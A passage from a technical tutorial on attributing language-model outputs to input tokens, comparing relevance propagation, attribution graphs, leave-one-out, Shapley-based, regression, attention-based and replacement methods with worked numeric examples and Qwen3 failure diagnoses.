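The second-order part adds information where the slope is zero but changing, as at the top of a hill, but not on a plateau, where the slope stays zero. In the min example at (1, 1), all second derivatives are zero and masking either input changes nothing, so HETA would also give both inputs a score of zero. The same is true of an example in the paper's appendix, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the function is flat and the Hessian is zero.

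It is also unclear whether Sᵢ captures interactions between tokens, though Pramanik and colleagues give such interactions as one reason for using it. Their appendix defines Sᵢ over all the second derivatives that involve token i, including those shared with other tokens, but the estimate in their algorithm uses only the derivatives within the token's own embedding. This estimate would miss, for example, the interaction between two copies of an instruction when either can replace the other.

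The masking part tests an actual large change, which neither first nor second derivatives do. The flow part lowers the scores of tokens that pass little information to the position of the prediction. But the flow ends at a position, not at a particular candidate token, so it is the same for the comma and " and".

Pramanik and colleagues removed each part of HETA in turn and averaged the results over four models. Span-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.72 without the second-order part, to 0.69 without masking, and to 0.64 without the flow. By that measure, the second-order part, which gives HETA its name, contributed least. Another measure compares the scores on the passage that contains the answer with those on an irrelevant passage. As they define it, this measure can't exceed 1, but they report 4.70 for the complete method, so its values are hard to interpret.

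HETA was also designed to explain the target's probability without a foil, and its scores, like the gradient norm, have no sign.

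## Relevance propagation

Gradient × input goes wrong at identifiable places inside a transformer. When two values are multiplied, their scores add up to twice the output, and when a value is rescaled, the scores of its parts cancel out. Relevance propagation changes the backward pass at those places so that each layer passes on exactly or approximately the total score it received. Tan and colleagues use such a method for their heatmaps.

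### Sharing out a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image networks, starts from the number to be explained, here the logit difference Δℓ. It treats this number as the total "relevance" at the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, LRP divides the relevance of each neuron (one entry in the layer's list of numbers) among the neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's value.

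Take a linear layer with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, and two outputs:

z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ = 6 + 4 = 10

z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ = −2 + 4 = 2

Suppose z₁ has received a relevance of 5 from the layers above and z₂ a relevance of 1. x₁ contributed 6 of z₁'s total of 10, so it gets 3 of the 5. It contributed −2 to z₂'s total of 2, so it gets −1 from z₂.

| | From z₁ | From z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
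| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 6 |

In general, with wᵢⱼ as the weight from input i to output j,

R(xᵢ) = Σ (xᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · R(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the outputs j.

A relevance of 6 enters the layer and 6 leaves it. This property is called conservation. If every layer has it, the context tokens' scores add up to Δℓ itself, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a reference input, as they would with integrated gradients.

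Many layers also add a constant, the bias. If z₁ had a bias of 2, its value would be 12, and a relevance of 6 would split into 3 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats the bias as one more input, so it counts the bias's share as preserved. But no token receives that share, so the token scores add up to less than the total relevance.

Individual scores can also become large even when their sum is conserved. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron, its value is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. Implementations add a small number ε to the denominator to limit this, and ε then absorbs a little relevance too.

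An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through unchanged. This solves the saturation example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where gradients and single removals assigned zero to both inputs. The output's relevance of 1 passes through the min to the sum, and each input supplied half of the sum, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gave the same answer but needed many backward passes to approximate it.

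### Attention, normalization and gates

Transformers contain operations that this proportional rule doesn't cover. CP-LRP and AttnLRP are two sets of rules for them. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduced CP-LRP, where "CP" stands for conservative propagation.

**Normalization.** Before each block, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Doubling the hidden state therefore barely changes the result, so gradient × input attributes almost no effect to it. Ali and colleagues prove that the scores below such a layer add up to the total above it times ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a small constant in the layer's denominator. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the scores below add up to about 0.001% of the total above.

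Both methods treat the divisor as a constant. For F = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), gradient × input gave 0.25 and −0.25. Holding the divisor at 2 turns F into x₁ / 2, and the scores become 0.5 and 0, which add up to the output. However, x₂ now scores 0 even though raising it would lower F.

**Attention weights times values.** An attention head computes a query at the position that gathers information and compares it with a key from each position it can read. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The head outputs a weighted sum of the values, which carry each position's content.

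Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, and the product, 4, has a relevance of 4. Gradient × input gives 4 to the weight and 4 to the value, 8 in all. CP-LRP treats the weight as a constant and gives all 4 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 2 to each.

This difference affects which tokens a relevance map can highlight. In a prompt with two dates, the wording of the question may determine which date an attention head copies. CP-LRP passes relevance through the head only to the copied date, while AttnLRP can also pass some to the question's wording.

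**The softmax.** AttnLRP has to carry the weights' half of the relevance further down, through the softmax, to the queries and keys. Its rule for an input xᵢ with output sᵢ is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σ R(sⱼ)),

which is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone. With inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 4 and the second none, the first input gets 2 × (4 − 0.88 × 4), or about 0.95, and the second gets 0. The other 3.05 disappears from the token scores.

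Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of conservation. A softmax over N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all the inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs and behaves like a bias. They add that rules that force conservation through the softmax can become numerically unstable. AttnLRP's token scores therefore don't have to add up to Δℓ, and a shortfall in negative scores doesn't have to appear as an excess of positive ones elsewhere.

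**Gated layers.** The feed-forward blocks of models such as Qwen3 and Llama multiply two branches, one of which gates the other. Because this is another product, relevance can be divided in the same two ways. AttnLRP's product rule gives half to each branch, while the alternative gives all of it to the branch that carries the signal and none to the gate.

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
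| Linear layer | in proportion to contributions | same |
| Activation function | passes everything on | same |
| Normalization | divisor held constant | same |
| Attention weight × value | all to the value | half to each |
| Softmax | receives nothing | gradient × input, part absorbed |
| Query × key | receives nothing | half to each |

The list may still be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation because they overlook positional encoding, the information about each token's position.

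### An ordinary gradient with some values frozen

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient × input produces the same scores as these rules if the backward pass treats certain values as constants, so none of the rules needs its own propagation program.

The proof for a linear layer is short. Write g(z) for the gradient of Δℓ with respect to z, and assume that relevance at the outputs already equals gradient × input, so R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · g(zⱼ). The chain rule gives g(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢⱼ · g(zⱼ). Multiplying by xᵢ and replacing g(zⱼ) with R(zⱼ) / zⱼ gives

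xᵢ · g(xᵢ) = Σ (xᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · R(zⱼ),

which is the LRP rule. In the example above, the gradients of z₁ and z₂ are 5/10 and 1/2, both 0.5. The gradient of x₁ is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives 2, as in the table. There is no division in this version, so it doesn't need ε.

The other operations need a small change to the forward pass that leaves every output unchanged. Neural network software can "detach" a value, which makes the backward pass treat it as a constant.

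- For normalization, the analyst detaches the divisor.
- For CP-LRP's attention rule, the analyst detaches the attention weights.
- For AttnLRP's rule, the analyst replaces a product a · b with ½ab plus a detached copy of ½ab. The sum is still ab, but the gradient is half as large, so each factor gets half the relevance.
- An activation function f(z) becomes z multiplied by a detached copy of f(z) / z.

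The analyst then runs one backward pass from Δℓ and multiplies each embedding by its gradient. Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP this way 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox that applies the rules explicitly.

The equivalence means that relevance is the gradient × input of a simplified model that has the same output but fewer ways for the input to affect it. Relevance doesn't directly measure the effect of removing a token.

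### Adding up contributions to the logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduce ALTI-Logit, which divides up the logit without a backward pass. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the logit is a sum of contributions from the blocks. ALTI-Logit measures each block's contribution, then splits each attention block's share among the positions it read, again holding the attention weights constant.

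Those positions already contain information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates how much each layer mixed the positions and multiplies these estimates across layers to trace contributions back to the original tokens. To make the method contrastive, the analyst measures each block's contribution to Δℓ instead of to one logit.

ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to tokens and records them only as amounts added by a particular layer. If a name led a feed-forward block to supply a wrong fact, the map would show that the block contributed to the error but not that the name triggered it.

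Arras and colleagues used contrastive scores to compare ALTI-Logit with the two LRP variants on subject-verb agreement. After "The keys in the drawer", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the map should highlight "keys". In each of their roughly 28,600 sentences, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as "drawer" does here. The table gives the subject's mean reciprocal rank, the measure Yin and Neubig used.

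| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three decompositions beat both gradient methods on every model tested, and unmodified gradient × input was hardly better than chance, so freezing a few values makes a large difference. But the best method for GPT-2 was not the best for Llama, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain why, since the architectures are similar. On Llama, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the special token that begins the text.

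The test covers only sentences where the model chose the right verb, so it shows less about errors. Scores also depend a good deal on the answer key. An earlier version by ALTI-Logit's developers counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to another verb. That version gave 0.60 for GPT-2 small, and the corrected one gives 0.81.

### The same function with different scores

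AttnLRP's equal split has a flaw: when a product has more than two factors, the relevance each one gets depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, where the values are 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24. If a program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the last step is 6 · 4. The 6 and the 4 each get a relevance of 12, and the 6 passes its share on to x₁ and x₂, which get 6 each. If the program multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

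| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁ · x₂) · x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting one input to zero, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The function and its gradients are the same, but the scores of x₁ and x₃ are swapped. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that LRP violates it in another kind of network.

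You and colleagues then built two small image classifiers without a softmax, so that the query, key and value matrices could be multiplied in either order. The networks shared their weights and classified handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one pixel at a time. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so a method can pass the invariance test and still be inaccurate.

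An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. A given model also runs in one fixed order, so two analysts with the same code will get the same map. But the problem can still arise in gated layers. Qwen3 computes each entry of the gated product as g · σ(g) · u, where σ maps g to a value between 0 and 1. Code normally computes g · σ(g) as a single activation function and then multiplies by u, so g and u each get half the relevance. If a programmer multiplied σ(g) by u first, g would get a half directly and a quarter through σ, and u would get only a quarter. The position's total relevance wouldn't change, because g and u both come from the same position, but it would be divided differently among the entries of the hidden state, which could change the scores of tokens further down.

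The equal split is a convention, so the analyst shouldn't read much into a modest difference between two AttnLRP scores, or compare scores from differently written versions of a model without checking that they agree.

### Skipping the softmax

The second part of the study by You and colleagues is more relevant to choosing a method. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared attribution scores with leave-one-out scores. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews.

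They also removed tokens cumulatively, once in ascending order of score and once in descending order. The removal gap is the difference between the model's outputs in the two runs. A larger gap means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
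| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, which propagates no relevance through the softmax, agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST. You et al. suggest two reasons. The softmax rule can credit tokens that had no particular effect when attention is spread evenly by default. Also, when several large inputs to the softmax are nearly equal, its slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one of them were removed.

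They also switched from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's a few layers at a time. On SST, switching only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than switching all twelve did. They conclude that the softmax does the most damage in the middle and late layers. Their IMDB results fit this less well, since switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30. The switch removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so we can't tell which one caused the disagreement.

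Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. It did worse than both LRP variants it was used to judge, with a smaller removal gap on both datasets. On IMDB, though, the test removed 16 tokens at a time, which puts single-token scores at a disadvantage. Leave-one-out also misses a token's influence when another token can replace it, and long reviews usually repeat their verdict.

Neither method is better overall. CP-LRP is simpler, and its scores are closer to the effect of removing single tokens in these tests. AttnLRP can assign relevance to the tokens that direct attention, and it did much better in the grammar tests on Llama. The choice may matter little for real failures, since Tan and colleagues found the two nearly equal in a deletion test.

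### Building an attribution graph

The backward pass computes relevance for every hidden state as well as the embeddings. Tan and colleagues use these intermediate scores to trace the path through the model by which each token affected Δℓ.

Each node of the map is one token position at one layer. Its score is the dot product of the hidden state and its gradient. One backward pass gives the scores of all nodes, but not the connections between them. The scores may show that "brackets" matters at layer 10 and that the last position matters at layer 11, but not whether relevance flowed between them.

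To find the edges into a node, the analyst takes h · g as the new number to explain, where h is the node's hidden state and g is its stored gradient, held fixed. A backward pass from h · g to a lower layer gives a gradient at each position there. Multiplying each gradient by the hidden state at its position gives the relevance that the position passes up to the node.

This takes one backward pass per node, so a prompt of 54 tokens would need 54 passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues reduce the number by batching, which lets a graphics processor handle several inputs at once. For example, they make eight copies of the lower layer's hidden states and start the backward pass from a different node in each copy. Seven passes then cover all 54 nodes, but each pass uses more memory.

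The result has far too many edges to read, so they prune it.

1. They discard nodes with an absolute relevance below 0.01.
2. For each pair of layers, they sort the edges by absolute relevance and keep the largest until these hold 85% of the total. With edges of 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10, and the first three edges stay.
3. They keep only nodes with a path to the last position at the last layer, where the model chooses the next token.

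The 85% applies to each pair of layers separately. Losses can compound over the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, so the remaining paths may hold much less than 85% of the relevance from the prompt to the output. Influence spread thinly over many tokens is the most likely to be lost.

### "First" against "<<"

The graph helps explain why Qwen3-0.6B strongly preferred "First" where the required brackets, "<<", belonged. The heatmap of input scores doesn't explain why the preference was so strong. The word "First" in the prompt, from the instruction "First repeat the request above", has a large positive score, as one would expect if the model was copying it. But "<<" and "brackets" have substantial negative scores, so the model did not simply ignore the required format.

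In the graph, the relevance of "<<" and "First" grows at similar rates through the lower layers. At layer 16, the absolute relevance of "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 and exceeds that of "First", as "<<" collects relevance from earlier tokens, including the words "brackets such as". Above layer 16, "First" makes large contributions to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only at layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" add up to more, so the model predicts the wrong token.

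An input score can't show this because it adds up all the routes from a token to the output. The graph suggests that the model had assembled the evidence for "<<" by the middle layers but transferred less of it to the position where the next token is predicted. This diagnosis is more specific than "the model overlooked the format", but it is still based only on relevance. Confirming it would require changing the contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 and checking whether "<<" becomes the top prediction.

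Tan and colleagues also analyzed the graphs of 23 failures that heatmaps had left unexplained. They divided the relevance at the last position into a part from the first token, a part from other tokens and a remainder, which they call self bias. With the first token's part excluded, self bias made up about 73% of the relevance in the early layers and about half after that. The name is somewhat misleading, because self bias includes what the position carried up from the layer below, some of which came from the context. The largest shifts between the parts typically came at layers 20 to 26. Tan and colleagues recommend trying corrections in the last six to eight layers.

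Some failures remain hard to explain even with a graph. In one mathematics case, most of the relevance came from the token that begins the text, and very little came from the reasoning in the context. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards the wrong answer, but an attention sink can also attract relevance for reasons unrelated to the particular error. Summing the relevance of each hidden state's entries also hides detail, because parts worth 9 and −8 appear as a node worth 1. When the model wrote "0" instead of "1" after "1.4", the cause may lie in how individual neurons computed the power, which a graph of whole hidden states cannot show.

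## Removing tokens, and what to put in their place

Gradients and relevance scores come from a run on the original prompt, so they can only estimate how the model's output would change if the prompt were different. An analyst can measure the change directly by removing a token and running the model again. The analyst then has to decide how to divide credit among tokens that act together, and what to put in the removed token's place.

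### Leave-one-out

Write x for the whole context and x∖i for the context without token i. The leave-one-out score for the target t is the fall in its logit:

scoreᵢ = ℓ(t | x) − ℓ(t | x∖i).

Yin and Neubig call this input erasure. Their contrastive version measures the fall in the logit difference instead:

scoreᵢ = Δℓ(x) − Δℓ(x∖i).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Δℓ for the comma after "halls" is 1.5. If removing "Shakespearean" lowers it to 0.9, the word scores 0.6 and supported the comma. If removing "commas" raises it to 2.3, that word scores −0.8, so it counted against the comma but not strongly enough to prevent it. All the other tokens stay in place, including the words the model had already written, because if the model started its answer again, it might never reach "halls", and there would be no comma to explain.

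Leave-one-out goes wrong when tokens depend on each other. Suppose a set of notes gives the wrong year, 1987, twice, and either mention is enough to cause the error. Removing one mention then has little effect, so neither appears to matter. This is called saturation. The opposite happens when the phrase "hot dog" leads a model to write "mustard" instead of "fur". Neither word would have this effect alone, so removing either one eliminates it, and leave-one-out credits each word with the whole effect.

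| Δℓ with these tokens present | "1987" twice | "hot" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only one | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each** | 0 | 3 |
| **Sum of the two scores** | 0 | 6 |

The two mentions of 1987 get no credit, although together they caused the whole preference. "Hot" and "dog" each get full credit, so their scores add up to twice the effect.

### Sharing the credit

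Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are tokens, and the payoff v(S) is the value of Δℓ when only the tokens in the set S are present. *Genshin*, a system for defending text classifiers against altered words, uses the standard formula to score tokens, as *Genshin* (2024) sets out:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i, and n is the number of tokens.

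The factorials account for the different orders in which the tokens can be added, one at a time, to an empty prompt. A token's Shapley value is the average change in Δℓ when it is added, taken over all these orders. Whichever mention of 1987 is added first raises Δℓ by 3 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1.5. With "hot dog", whichever word is added first contributes nothing and the other adds 3, so each again averages 1.5. The values in each pair now sum to 3, the full effect.

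But the Shapley values are the same in both cases, even though the errors need different fixes. Deleting "hot" would fix the "mustard" error, while deleting one mention of 1987 would change nothing. Leave-one-out scores reflect this difference (3 for "hot" and 0 for the mention of 1987), so they are still useful alongside Shapley values.

An exact calculation needs every subset of the prompt, and 20 tokens already have more than a million. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, therefore use a sample:

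1. They run the model on the full prompt and keep its response.
2. They remove each token alone, then add a random selection of other subsets.
3. For each reduced prompt, they generate a new response and measure how similar its wording is to the original.
4. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

The last step doesn't give Shapley values when there are more than two tokens, because it leaves out the factorial weights. If the notes mention 1987 three times, each mention has a Shapley value of 1. Plain averages over all subsets give each mention 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, so the three scores add up to 2.25 instead of 3.

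When TokenSHAP samples only the subsets that each leave out one token, it ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that a few extra subsets could add noise, and that accuracy improved only once the sample included about 40% of all subsets. Long prompts have far too many subsets to sample that share, so the random subsets may add little except noise to their scores.

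Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show almost no gap, so the test was noisy.

*llmSHAP* (2025) calls TokenSHAP's sampling unstable and adds that random decoding can break the guarantees behind Shapley values, since the same subset of tokens can produce a different response each time. It proposes deterministic variants to restore these guarantees. Using Δℓ at a fixed position as the payoff avoids the decoding problem, because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

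### Fitting a simple model to many removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many parts of the context at once and fit a linear model to the results. The parts are usually sentences. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in, and the language model computes the probability p of its original statement from what remains. After several such runs, a regression finds one weight per sentence so that the weights of the sentences present predict

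log (p / (1 − p)).

These weights are the attribution scores. For a single target token, this quantity already contrasts the target with every other token in the vocabulary. To contrast it with one particular foil, an analyst can fit the weights to Δℓ instead.

The regression also penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response. The number of removals needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the length of the context.

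ContextCite is well suited to some errors, such as when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, but removing parts of the context can still find the sentence the model misread. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in contexts, ContextCite ranked the malicious instruction first in more than 95% of successful attacks.

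The linear model's predictions fit less well for single words than for sentences, probably because a statement can depend on many words and because words depend more on each other. Repeated facts are also a problem, since a linear model adds up a separate effect for each removal. With three mentions of 1987 and no penalty, the regression on Δℓ would give each a weight of 0.75, the same as the plain averages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few removals and checking whether the fitted model predicts them.

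Earlier output can hide the influence of the prompt. In one example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The prompt supplied the year of birth, but removing it may hardly change the second sentence, because the model can still get the year from its own first sentence.

A weighted regression can also estimate Shapley values, as in Kernel SHAP. It gives much more weight to runs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the text. With ten sentences, a run that leaves out one counts 70 times as much as a run that leaves out five. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, weighting all runs equally found more influential sentences, especially with few runs.

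Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, instead limit how many parts they remove at once, so that the text stays close to the original. They first score sentences and then divide only the important ones into phrases or words. The limit is a drawback when information is repeated. If the limit is two and the wrong year appears three times, no run removes all three mentions.

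### Predicting removals from attention

ContextCite has to learn new weights for every prompt. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduce AT2, which learns once for each language model. It uses the attention weights that the model computes anyway:

scoreᵢ = Σ θₕ · aₕ(i), where the sum runs over all attention heads h.

Here aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to token i when the model writes the output, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. The coefficients were chosen to best predict the effects of removing random parts of the context, with 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples.

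The coefficients matter because heads do different things. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the report of the game, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all heads gave poor results for this model. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals, even when it was trained on general examples instead of the task at hand.

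For error diagnosis, AT2 has a limitation that these results don't show. The attention at "halls" is the same whether the next token is a comma or " and", so AT2 gives both candidates the same map. It can show which tokens matter at that position, but not which of them favored the comma.

### Suppressing attention

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) makes the model attend less to one token at a time, without changing the text. It multiplies the token's raw attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax, by 0.1 in every head and layer, then measures how much less probable the target becomes. In the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" lowered the probability of "fries" the most.

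Multiplying a token's raw score by 0.1 does not always reduce attention to it, because raw scores can be negative. Suppose a head gives two tokens raw scores of 2 and −1, so their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Suppressing the weaker token this way changes its score from −1 to −0.1, which raises its weight from 0.05 to 0.11.

Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing single tokens would often fail when the input repeats information, so they suppress tokens with similar embeddings together. This matters most for images, where one object covers many patches. In the notes with two mentions of 1987, suppressing both together would change each mention's score from 0 to the full effect. The method would probably miss a paraphrase such as "the year before 1988", since the paraphrase's individual tokens needn't resemble "1987".

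### Optimizing attention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, started from an experiment in which a long prompt gave contradictory passwords, first "Yin", then "Vin", then "Kin". The model favored "Yin". As they increased a bias added to the raw attention scores of the message containing "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

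Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), searches for such biases automatically. Each context token gets one bias αᵢ, which the model adds to the token's raw attention score in every head and layer. A bias of 1 makes the token's weight about 2.7 times as large before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. The search adjusts the biases to minimize

L(α) = −log p(t | x, α) + λ · Σ σ(αᵢ).

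The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. In the penalty, σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 for very negative biases to 1 for very positive ones, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The learned biases are the attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but these made the search less stable without improving the scores.

The penalty is meant to keep irrelevant tokens from getting high scores, but it is already 0.5 at a bias of zero, so it pushes an irrelevant token towards being ignored rather than back to its original attention. It also barely distinguishes large biases, since σ(4) is 0.98 and σ(8) is almost exactly 1.

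If every context token has a bias, the objective has no minimum. Subtracting the same positive number from all the biases lowers the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences. With two tokens, for example, changing the biases from 2 and 0 to −3 and −5 reduces the sum in the penalty from 1.38 to 0.05. The size of the final biases therefore depends on where the search starts and when it stops. Their order may still be informative, and ABO did better than older methods in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

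### Could have, or did

A high ABO score shows that the target is more probable when the model attends more to a token, but not that the token produced the target. If an analyst ran ABO with "Vin" as the target, the second message would probably score high, because extra attention to it raises the probability of "Vin". But the model favored "Yin", even though the second message could have led it to produce "Vin".

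In error diagnosis, the target is a token the model did write, which makes the gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the model copied 1987 from the first mention and didn't use the second. More attention to either mention would make 1987 more probable, so both could score high. The penalty helps somewhat because it pushes all the biases down, and the biases on tokens the target needs will fall less. An ABO score therefore combines how much the target's probability would rise with more attention to a token and how much it would fall with less, and only the fall resembles a removal score.

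In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, 20% of the 20 students in a dance class took contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students took jazz, and the rest took hip-hop. A DeepSeek reasoning model calculated 25% of all 20 students instead and answered that 55% took hip-hop. When the researchers increased the model's attention to "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60%. The experiment identifies a word that can help repair the error, but it doesn't show which tokens led the model to use all 20 students.

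### What stands in for a missing token

The symbol x∖i does not specify what the model reads in place of token i. The table shows how this choice could affect the score of "commas" in "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response". The original Δℓ is 1.5, and the numbers are invented.

| In place of "commas" | What the model reads | Δℓ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "use any in your response" | 1.9 | −0.4 |
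| A space | the same, with an extra space | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Zero vector | an embedding that matches no token | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Padding token | the end of a document | 2.6 | −1.1 |
| "emojis" | a different rule | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| "punctuation" | a stricter rule | 1.4 | 0.1 |

An analyst who replaced the word "commas" only with the zero vector would conclude that it pushed the model toward the comma, while one who replaced it with "emojis" would conclude the opposite. Both scores are correct, but they measure different changes.

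**Zero vectors.** Yin and Neubig set the removed token's embedding to zero, but the model still processes that position as a strange token. The first layer's attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the position's hidden state, and later positions can attend to the result.

**Padding and mask tokens.** Some models, such as BERT, were trained to predict words hidden by a special mask token. Models that only predict the next token usually have no mask token. They often have a padding token for making texts equally long, but the model normally doesn't see it during training. In Qwen3, the padding token also marks the end of a document, so using it to replace a removed token may lead the model to treat the instruction as part of an earlier, unrelated text.

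**Whitespace.** Zhang and colleagues replaced words that triggered toxic output with spaces. Spaces are common in the text models process, so a space is a less unusual input than a zero vector. But spaces sometimes carry meaning. In Python, for example, changing the spaces at the start of a line can change what the program does.

**Deletion.** Deleting a token leaves no odd symbol behind, but it can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie, so the middle sentence's score includes the effect of falsely stating that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

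Deleting a token also moves every later token one position earlier, which changes how models that encode absolute positions, such as GPT-2, encode each of those tokens. Many newer models encode the distance between tokens instead. In those models, deleting a token from the prompt brings "halls" one position closer to everything before the gap and leaves its distance to everything after the gap unchanged. A shift of one position probably matters little, but ContextCite removes about half the context in each run, so an instruction 1,000 tokens back may end up only 500 back.

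AT2's training avoids this by hiding the removed tokens with an attention mask, so the other tokens can't attend to them but keep their original positions. An analyst who has to delete tokens can estimate the effect of the position shift by deleting an irrelevant token at about the same place.

### Words from another model

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace tokens with words that fit. ReAGent starts with random scores. In each round it picks 30% of the context tokens at random and replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa, a smaller language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides. It then measures the fall in the target's probability, Δp, and raises the underlying scores of the replaced tokens by

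log ((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)).

When replacing tokens lowers the probability of the output, the method raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of all the others by the same amount. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5 and each score changes by about 1.1. Over many rounds, the scores of tokens that matter should rise, because the probability falls whenever they are among those replaced.

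ReAGent stops when it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and the target is still among the model's top three candidates. This rule can fail for errors that a model makes by default. If Qwen3-0.6B would put a comma after "halls" under almost any prompt, the first check could succeed, and ReAGent would return its random starting scores.

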